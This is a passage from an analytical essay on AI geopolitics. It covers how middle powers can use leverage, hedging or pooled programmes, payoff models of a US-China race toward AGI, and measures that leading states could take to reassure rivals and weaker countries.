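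MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, explain why such deals have to come early. Before anyone has won, both superpowers might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. If a country values resources by their square root, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 to it and the gamble only 0.2. After one country wins, it no longer has a reason to share. But a middle power with almost no chance of winning offers the others little by giving up that chance. To get a place in the deal, it has to offer chips, money or political support, which lose value as the leader learns to do without them.

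*‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) makes a similar objection to ordinary commercial deals. If European factories let American models into their internal systems, they will reveal their processes, prices and trade secrets, and will find it hard to switch supplier. Caffarra argues that profits go to the side with better alternatives and that long-term contracts rarely hold once circumstances change. European companies learned this from app stores and search engines, whose owners changed the terms once businesses depended on them. Caffarra sees open-weight models as a way to avoid this dependence, but they improve a factory's bargaining position only while they are nearly as good as the American ones.

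Some of Davidson's smaller demands avoid these problems. Allies could press for published rules for AI systems used by the US government, and for military AI that obeys international law. These measures would not restrain a determined superpower, but they would make a change of policy easier to notice.

### Hedging between the two leaders

A state can also avoid choosing. It might run American models on American chips in its banks, use Chinese open-weight models where cost matters most, and build its own systems for defence. Tran calls countries with the technical strength and freedom to do this "technological swing states". The term comes from American elections, where both parties court states that could vote either way.

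Tran uses South Korea to show how delay can be valuable. More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for its defence. When Washington tightened its chip controls in 2022 and 2023, Seoul negotiated waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories, rather than defying the controls or pulling its companies out of China. The waivers gave the companies time to plan investments worth billions of dollars.

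But the waivers depended on American goodwill, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of a 2025 American framework for chip exports as partial protection, but the Trump administration dropped the framework that May.

Singapore hedges more actively. It works with the United States, China and the EU on separate subjects, and hosts data centres and undersea cables that its neighbours rely on. India tries to influence the rules, for example by using its 2023 G20 presidency to give development more weight in discussions of AI. These strategies give both countries influence over standards and trade, but no say in how fast the superpowers develop AI.

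In poorer countries, companies may hedge between American and Chinese AI without a government plan. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, finds that African developers treat the choice between American and Chinese models as a practical matter of cost, access and control. Munga thinks Washington is so focused on reaching the frontier first that it is neglecting the competition to spread AI widely.

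The superpowers could make hedging harder. The EU at first stayed out of the American-led Pax Silica initiative but joined in late June 2026. That August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter which, as Brookings describes it, tells governments that they cannot combine membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan had joined while signing up to Pax Silica. But the wording could also cover an independent project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

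In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht explains when neutrality is possible. If both superpowers want to sell as much AI as they can, a middle power with enough income can buy from either. If both withhold their best models for military reasons, it has to pick a patron and prove that it can keep secrets. The hardest case is when the United States restricts access while China sells its models cheaply or gives them away. A country might then save money by using Chinese models, but later find that it needs American ones for its defence and has lost its chance to get them.

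### When each strategy pays

The best choice depends on how fast AI improves and how much better the best models are than the alternatives. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment build four scenarios from these two variables. They call the second variable the frontier premium.

They place Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the gap is large. The names of the other three scenarios suggest where each belongs. The last column of the table is an inference from the costs and risks of each strategy.

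| Scenario | Speed of progress | Frontier premium | What is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Leverage over the supply chain, or a patron |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | An access agreement now, and possibly a pooled programme |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Very rapid adoption, using whichever models are available |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Steady adoption, hedging and specialised domestic models |

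In Chokepoint World, American developers learn to stop competitors from copying their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap with China grows quickly. Washington then has the means and a reason to restrict access to its best systems. A domestic fallback would give little protection. A country would want its own frontier programme more than in any other scenario, but would find it hardest to build one because the leaders would be pulling ahead so fast.

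A pooled programme is most promising when AI progress is slow and the gap between frontier models and freely available ones is large. If a coalition needed four years to build its data centres, the frontier would not have advanced very far in that time, and success would be worth a lot. If the gap were small, the same $500 billion would mostly buy what members could download for free.

When cheap models are nearly as good as the best, the advantage goes to countries that use them well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Doing so requires reliable access to frontier models, but not a frontier programme of their own.

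A small premium would not necessarily make a model cheap to build. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a scenario called "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. A country could then switch suppliers easily but still be unable to produce its own models.

Winter-Levy and colleagues recognise that speed and the premium are connected. A lag measured in months matters more when progress is faster. If hacking ability doubles every five months, an open model six months behind has a bit over two-fifths of the best model's capability. If it doubled every two months, an open model with the same lag would have only an eighth. Faster progress could therefore move a country from a world in which its fallback was adequate to Chokepoint World, even if open-weight developers stayed the same number of months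 behind.

This uncertainty is a reason to favour strategies that work in several scenarios. Winter-Levy and colleagues think that control of a chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But such positions take a long time to build. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much AI would need them. A country that starts now has to guess what the leading developers will be unable to make for themselves in the 2030s.

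## How the responses of other states change the race

When a government threatens a frontier programme, withholds supplies from it or starts one of its own, the leading states might respond by slowing down, but they might also speed up, hide their work or move it out of reach.

### How pressure can backfire

A leader that expects an embargo has a reason to start its largest training runs early and to stockpile chips, as Chinese chipmakers did with Dutch lithography machines. A threat of sabotage can also speed up a programme if the leader thinks it can finish before its rivals are ready to strike.

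Secrecy is a poor solution, as Katzke and Futerman explain. If foreign spies can still get into the programme, rivals can steal its models and keep up at little cost. If spies cannot get in, rivals may attack because they see no other way to stop the programme. Strict security could also deter talented researchers, and concentrating the work at one guarded site would make it easier to destroy.

Spreading the work over many sites avoids that last problem but could make a later treaty harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman are confident that states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, but less confident if developers learned to train it across scattered sites. A government that threatens to bomb data centres therefore gives the leader in the race a reason to develop distributed training methods.

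In their view, a country could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would have little need to race. It might hide its progress, though that is unlikely at the current scale of training. Or its rivals might think they could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. A successful new programme abroad would help create the third.

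### A payoff table for two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a single choice by each of two countries. Without knowing the other's decision, each decides whether to develop AGI carefully or to race by putting less effort into reducing risks. In this model, exactly one of them develops AGI first.

To illustrate the model, suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. The countries have equal chances of coming first if they make the same choice, but one that races alone has a 70% chance. If either races, both suffer the same expected loss from accidents, misuse or war. With a loss of 10, a country that races alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10, or 66. Each cell in the last two columns gives country 1's payoff, then country 2's.

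| Country 1 | Country 2 | Shared loss of 10 | Shared loss of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Careful | Races | 34, 66 | 14, 46 |
| Races | Careful | 66, 34 | 46, 14 |
| Races | Races | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

With a shared loss of 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 66 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 50, although both would have got 60 if neither had raced.

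With a loss of 30, a country does better by doing what it expects the other to do. If it expects the other to be careful, being careful gives it 60 and racing gives it 46. If it expects the other to race, racing gives it 30 and being careful gives it 14. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

The switch happens at a loss of 16. Racing raises a country's chance of coming first by 20 percentage points, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so racing gains it 16 before counting the loss. More generally, let x be a careful country's chance of beating a racing one, A and B the benefits of coming first and second, and c the shared loss. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

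(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller.

Even in a trust dilemma, each country needs some confidence that the other will be careful. In this example, being careful is the better bet if a country thinks the probability of this is above 16/c, where c is the loss. That threshold is 80% for a loss of 20, 53% for 30 and 16% for 100. Inspections would therefore have to be very good if the countries only slightly preferred mutual restraint, but fairly weak ones might be enough if both thought a race would be disastrous.

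### What the three papers conclude

Abraham and colleagues model the United States and China as identical and assume that the two countries agree about the benefits and risks. They conclude that the incentives will favour racing until both countries recognise the dangers and can check on each other, but they do not say which game the two countries are playing.

They also model a race over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one strategy, mutual care is stable as long as its extra return per round, compared with racing alone, exceeds the temptation to race multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in that round. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the temptation is 66 minus 60, or 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, being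 careful has to earn only 0.7 more per round than racing alone would. At 50% it has to earn 6 more, and at 80%, 24 more.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma, in which the dangers of a race are large enough that each would prefer not to build superintelligence if it trusted the other not to. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these assumptions, a race risks both war and loss of control of the AI. The few people in charge of such a powerful AI could also overpower the rest of their country, so the United States might lose its democracy through a race meant to protect it.

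The paper's payoff table seems to contain a mistake. Read in the usual order, it makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other country does. Swapping the two outcomes in which only one country cooperates produces the trust dilemma the paper describes, where a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. But the payoffs are illustrative, so 11% is not an estimate of how good inspections would have to be.

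The argument is weaker if leaders do not share their country's interests. A president who expected to control a superintelligence might not count the concentration of power as a loss. Another example in the paper shows that a little distrust can restart a race. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States thinks both outcomes are equally bad, it will build one.

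Their confidence in inspections also looks dated. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but the leading companies now automate their own research with models they also sell. Vaynman and Volpe's warning that military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI therefore applies to superintelligence too.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 paper on a moratorium, models two countries, one of which can be ahead of the other. Each can pause or race. Pausing makes a country's own programme completely safe, while racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that country wins, a figure based on surveys of AI experts. The paper expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

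Their formulas show how great the harm from a catastrophe must be. In a winner-takes-all race between two equal countries, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if that harm would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

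In the RAND model, by contrast, no loss is large enough to make a country stay careful when its rival races, because the model assumes that both countries suffer the loss once either races, even if the careful one wins. In the May 2026 paper, the danger depends on how the winner behaved, so a careful country can prevent a catastrophe by winning. That assumption is more realistic for loss of control, while RAND's fits war or misuse, which could do harm before anyone wins.

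If the two countries are unequal, one may race while the other pauses. Suppose the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused. By the same formulas, it should pause, even against a racing rival, once the harm from a catastrophe would be about 1.4 times the value of winning. The laggard should keep racing until the harm reaches 3.6 times that value, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those values only the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion".

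The researchers argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing opinion polls, open letters and the AI safety institutes that several countries have created since 2023. These sources are reasonable evidence of growing concern, but they do not show whether any government puts the cost above or below 1.6. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

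The three papers also use "restraint" to mean different things. Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement not to build superintelligence. In the RAND model, careful countries still build AGI, and one still gets it first. The May 2026 paper uses the word "moratorium", but in its model, when both countries pause, one still wins the race safely. The model therefore supports slower, safer development more than a permanent ban. The distinction matters to a country outside the race because, under slower development, it could escape a catastrophe and still face a superpower with a decisive lead.

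Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), models a race in which countries can attack each other's programmes. Root finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a one-off game, although cooperation would bring both the highest growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse in the model. Root also finds that growing risks to everyone could create the conditions for cooperation.

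### Adding a third country

These models all have two players. The May 2026 paper predicts that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, but that prediction is about additional competitors, and most countries outside the lead cannot win the race. They would still share the loss if it went wrong, and they can change the leaders' payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma with a shared loss of 10, a coalition could penalise any country that races and lift the penalty when it stops. A penalty above 6 would turn the game into a trust dilemma, because racing alone would then yield less than the 60 each country gets when both are careful. A penalty above 16 would make being careful the best choice even against a racing rival. But a penalty that continued after a leader slowed down would give the leader no reason to stop, because it would reduce the payoffs from racing and from being careful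 equally.

The penalty also has to apply to both leaders. If only the United States faced a penalty of 20, the United States would be careful while China raced, and the payoffs would be 34 for the United States and 66 for China. The embargoes that middle powers could most readily impose have this weakness, since they would hurt the United States more than China.

A new frontier programme could undo an agreement between the leaders. Suppose the shared loss is 30 and both leaders are careful, but a third country races recklessly. In the RAND model, the loss is the same however many countries race, so the leaders can no longer avoid it by holding back. Racing would gain each of them 16 without adding to the loss, so both would start racing again. A small national model for hospitals and tax offices would not have this effect, but a pooled programme near the frontier might, unless its members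 accepted the same limits as the leaders.

Supply controls can also affect the risk of catastrophe, less obviously, by changing the size of the lead. Suppose a catastrophe would be 2.5 times as bad as winning would be good, and the frontrunner starts with the 88% advantage described above. The frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6% under the formulas in the May 2026 paper. If an embargo made the two countries equal, they would be in a trust dilemma, in which they might both pause, reducing the risk to zero in the model, or both race, raising it to 15%. An embargo that narrowed the American lead could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on whether the two superpowers trusted each other.

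Before AGI arrives, third countries could also reward careful developers by buying more from those that accept inspections. That might work while AGI seemed distant, but the RAND model implies that the necessary reward grows rapidly as AGI gets closer. Raising the value of coming second would also help. If it were 60 instead of 20, the gain from racing would fall from 16 to 8, which is less than the shared loss of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. Third countries could press both superpowers for a sharing agreement that raised this value, but the winner would still have to honour it.

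### What leaders can do about other countries' fear

A leading state can also try to make an attack on its programme less likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

The leading state can make an attack on its programme less likely to succeed, for example by hardening or concealing its data centres or by keeping spare capacity, possibly in allied countries. It pays most of the cost in advance, and duplicated facilities and tighter security can slow its own research. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can choose the weakest point. The leader could also strike first at a rival's means of attack, but if the United States or China did this to the other, it might start a major war.

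Threatening retaliation may look easier to a country that already has powerful armed forces. But a threat to destroy the attacker's own AI programme may not deter a country that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its programme to stop the leader's. Retaliation also requires knowing who was responsible, which is hard after a covert cyberattack or sabotage. Precise red lines make a threat more believable, but they also show an opponent how far it can safely go.

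Reassurance means making peace more attractive than an attack. The United States could exchange technology with its rivals, open some of its work to inspection or deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose under MAIM. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words. He expects rewards to work best when they last only while each side behaves well. For now, he thinks this approach may reassure other countries more than it reassures China.

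No leader can pursue all three approaches fully. Strong protection conflicts with deliberate vulnerability, shared technology can strengthen a potential attacker, and the forces needed for retaliation may alarm the countries the leader is trying to reassure. Backup capacity and better ways of tracing attacks are more promising because they help the defender without adding much to its power to attack.

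The Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, relies mainly on protection and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster and keep its options open however the race went. The idea draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, such as the secure second strike, which gives a country less reason to fire first.

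A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would also have less reason to attack the rival beforehand. With that expectation, the United States would be less likely to attack China, and perhaps a middle power with a new frontier programme. But nobody can prepare a precise defence against weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent. Some defences would also look threatening to other countries, since a system that tracks an opponent's drones or submarines can help to destroy them.

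### Reassuring weaker states

China mainly needs to know that it will not face a sudden American attack or a decisive American lead. Weaker states share those fears, but many also worry about losing access to AI, being harmed by someone else's accident or having no say in what the superpowers decide. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help.

| Measure by the leading state | Main competitor | Weaker states |
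|---|---|---|
| Better protection for data centres | Little reassurance, since the programme becomes harder to stop | Little reassurance, for the same reason |
| Threats of retaliation | May deter an attack but could increase fear | Could increase fear, except among allies under the leader's protection |
| A private channel for reporting AI incidents | Useful in a crisis | Useful only if someone passes on the warning |
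| Guaranteed access to models | Unlikely to receive it | Reduces the fear of being cut off, but not of domination |
| Help with finding and fixing software flaws | Some benefit from shared software | Direct protection against many cyberattacks |
| Limits on military AI that outsiders can check | Considerable reassurance | Considerable reassurance if they can see the results |
| A verified slowdown by both superpowers | More time to catch up and test for danger | More time to prepare and less risk of accidents |

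An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent either from mistaking an accident for an attack, but Brazil or Vietnam might hear about a runaway AI system only after it had spread. The superpowers would give up little by adding other governments to the channel, though they would probably hold back details that exposed their own weaknesses.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and AI companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring distinct hardware or verifiable markers. This could help a country such as the United Arab Emirates find out whether an American data centre on its territory was serving the American military. But the cartel's members would write the rules and could change them. Weaker states would have more reason to trust the system if their own inspectors could check the markers.

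Mueller also suggests that a multinational AI programme might reassure China even if it excluded China, as long as America's allies seemed able to restrain the United States. It could also reassure other countries that trust some of those allies more than they trust Washington. But the allies would need real power to restrain the United States, such as a vote on military uses of the AI. Washington would have little reason to give them that power while it was ahead and did not need their chips, money or electricity.
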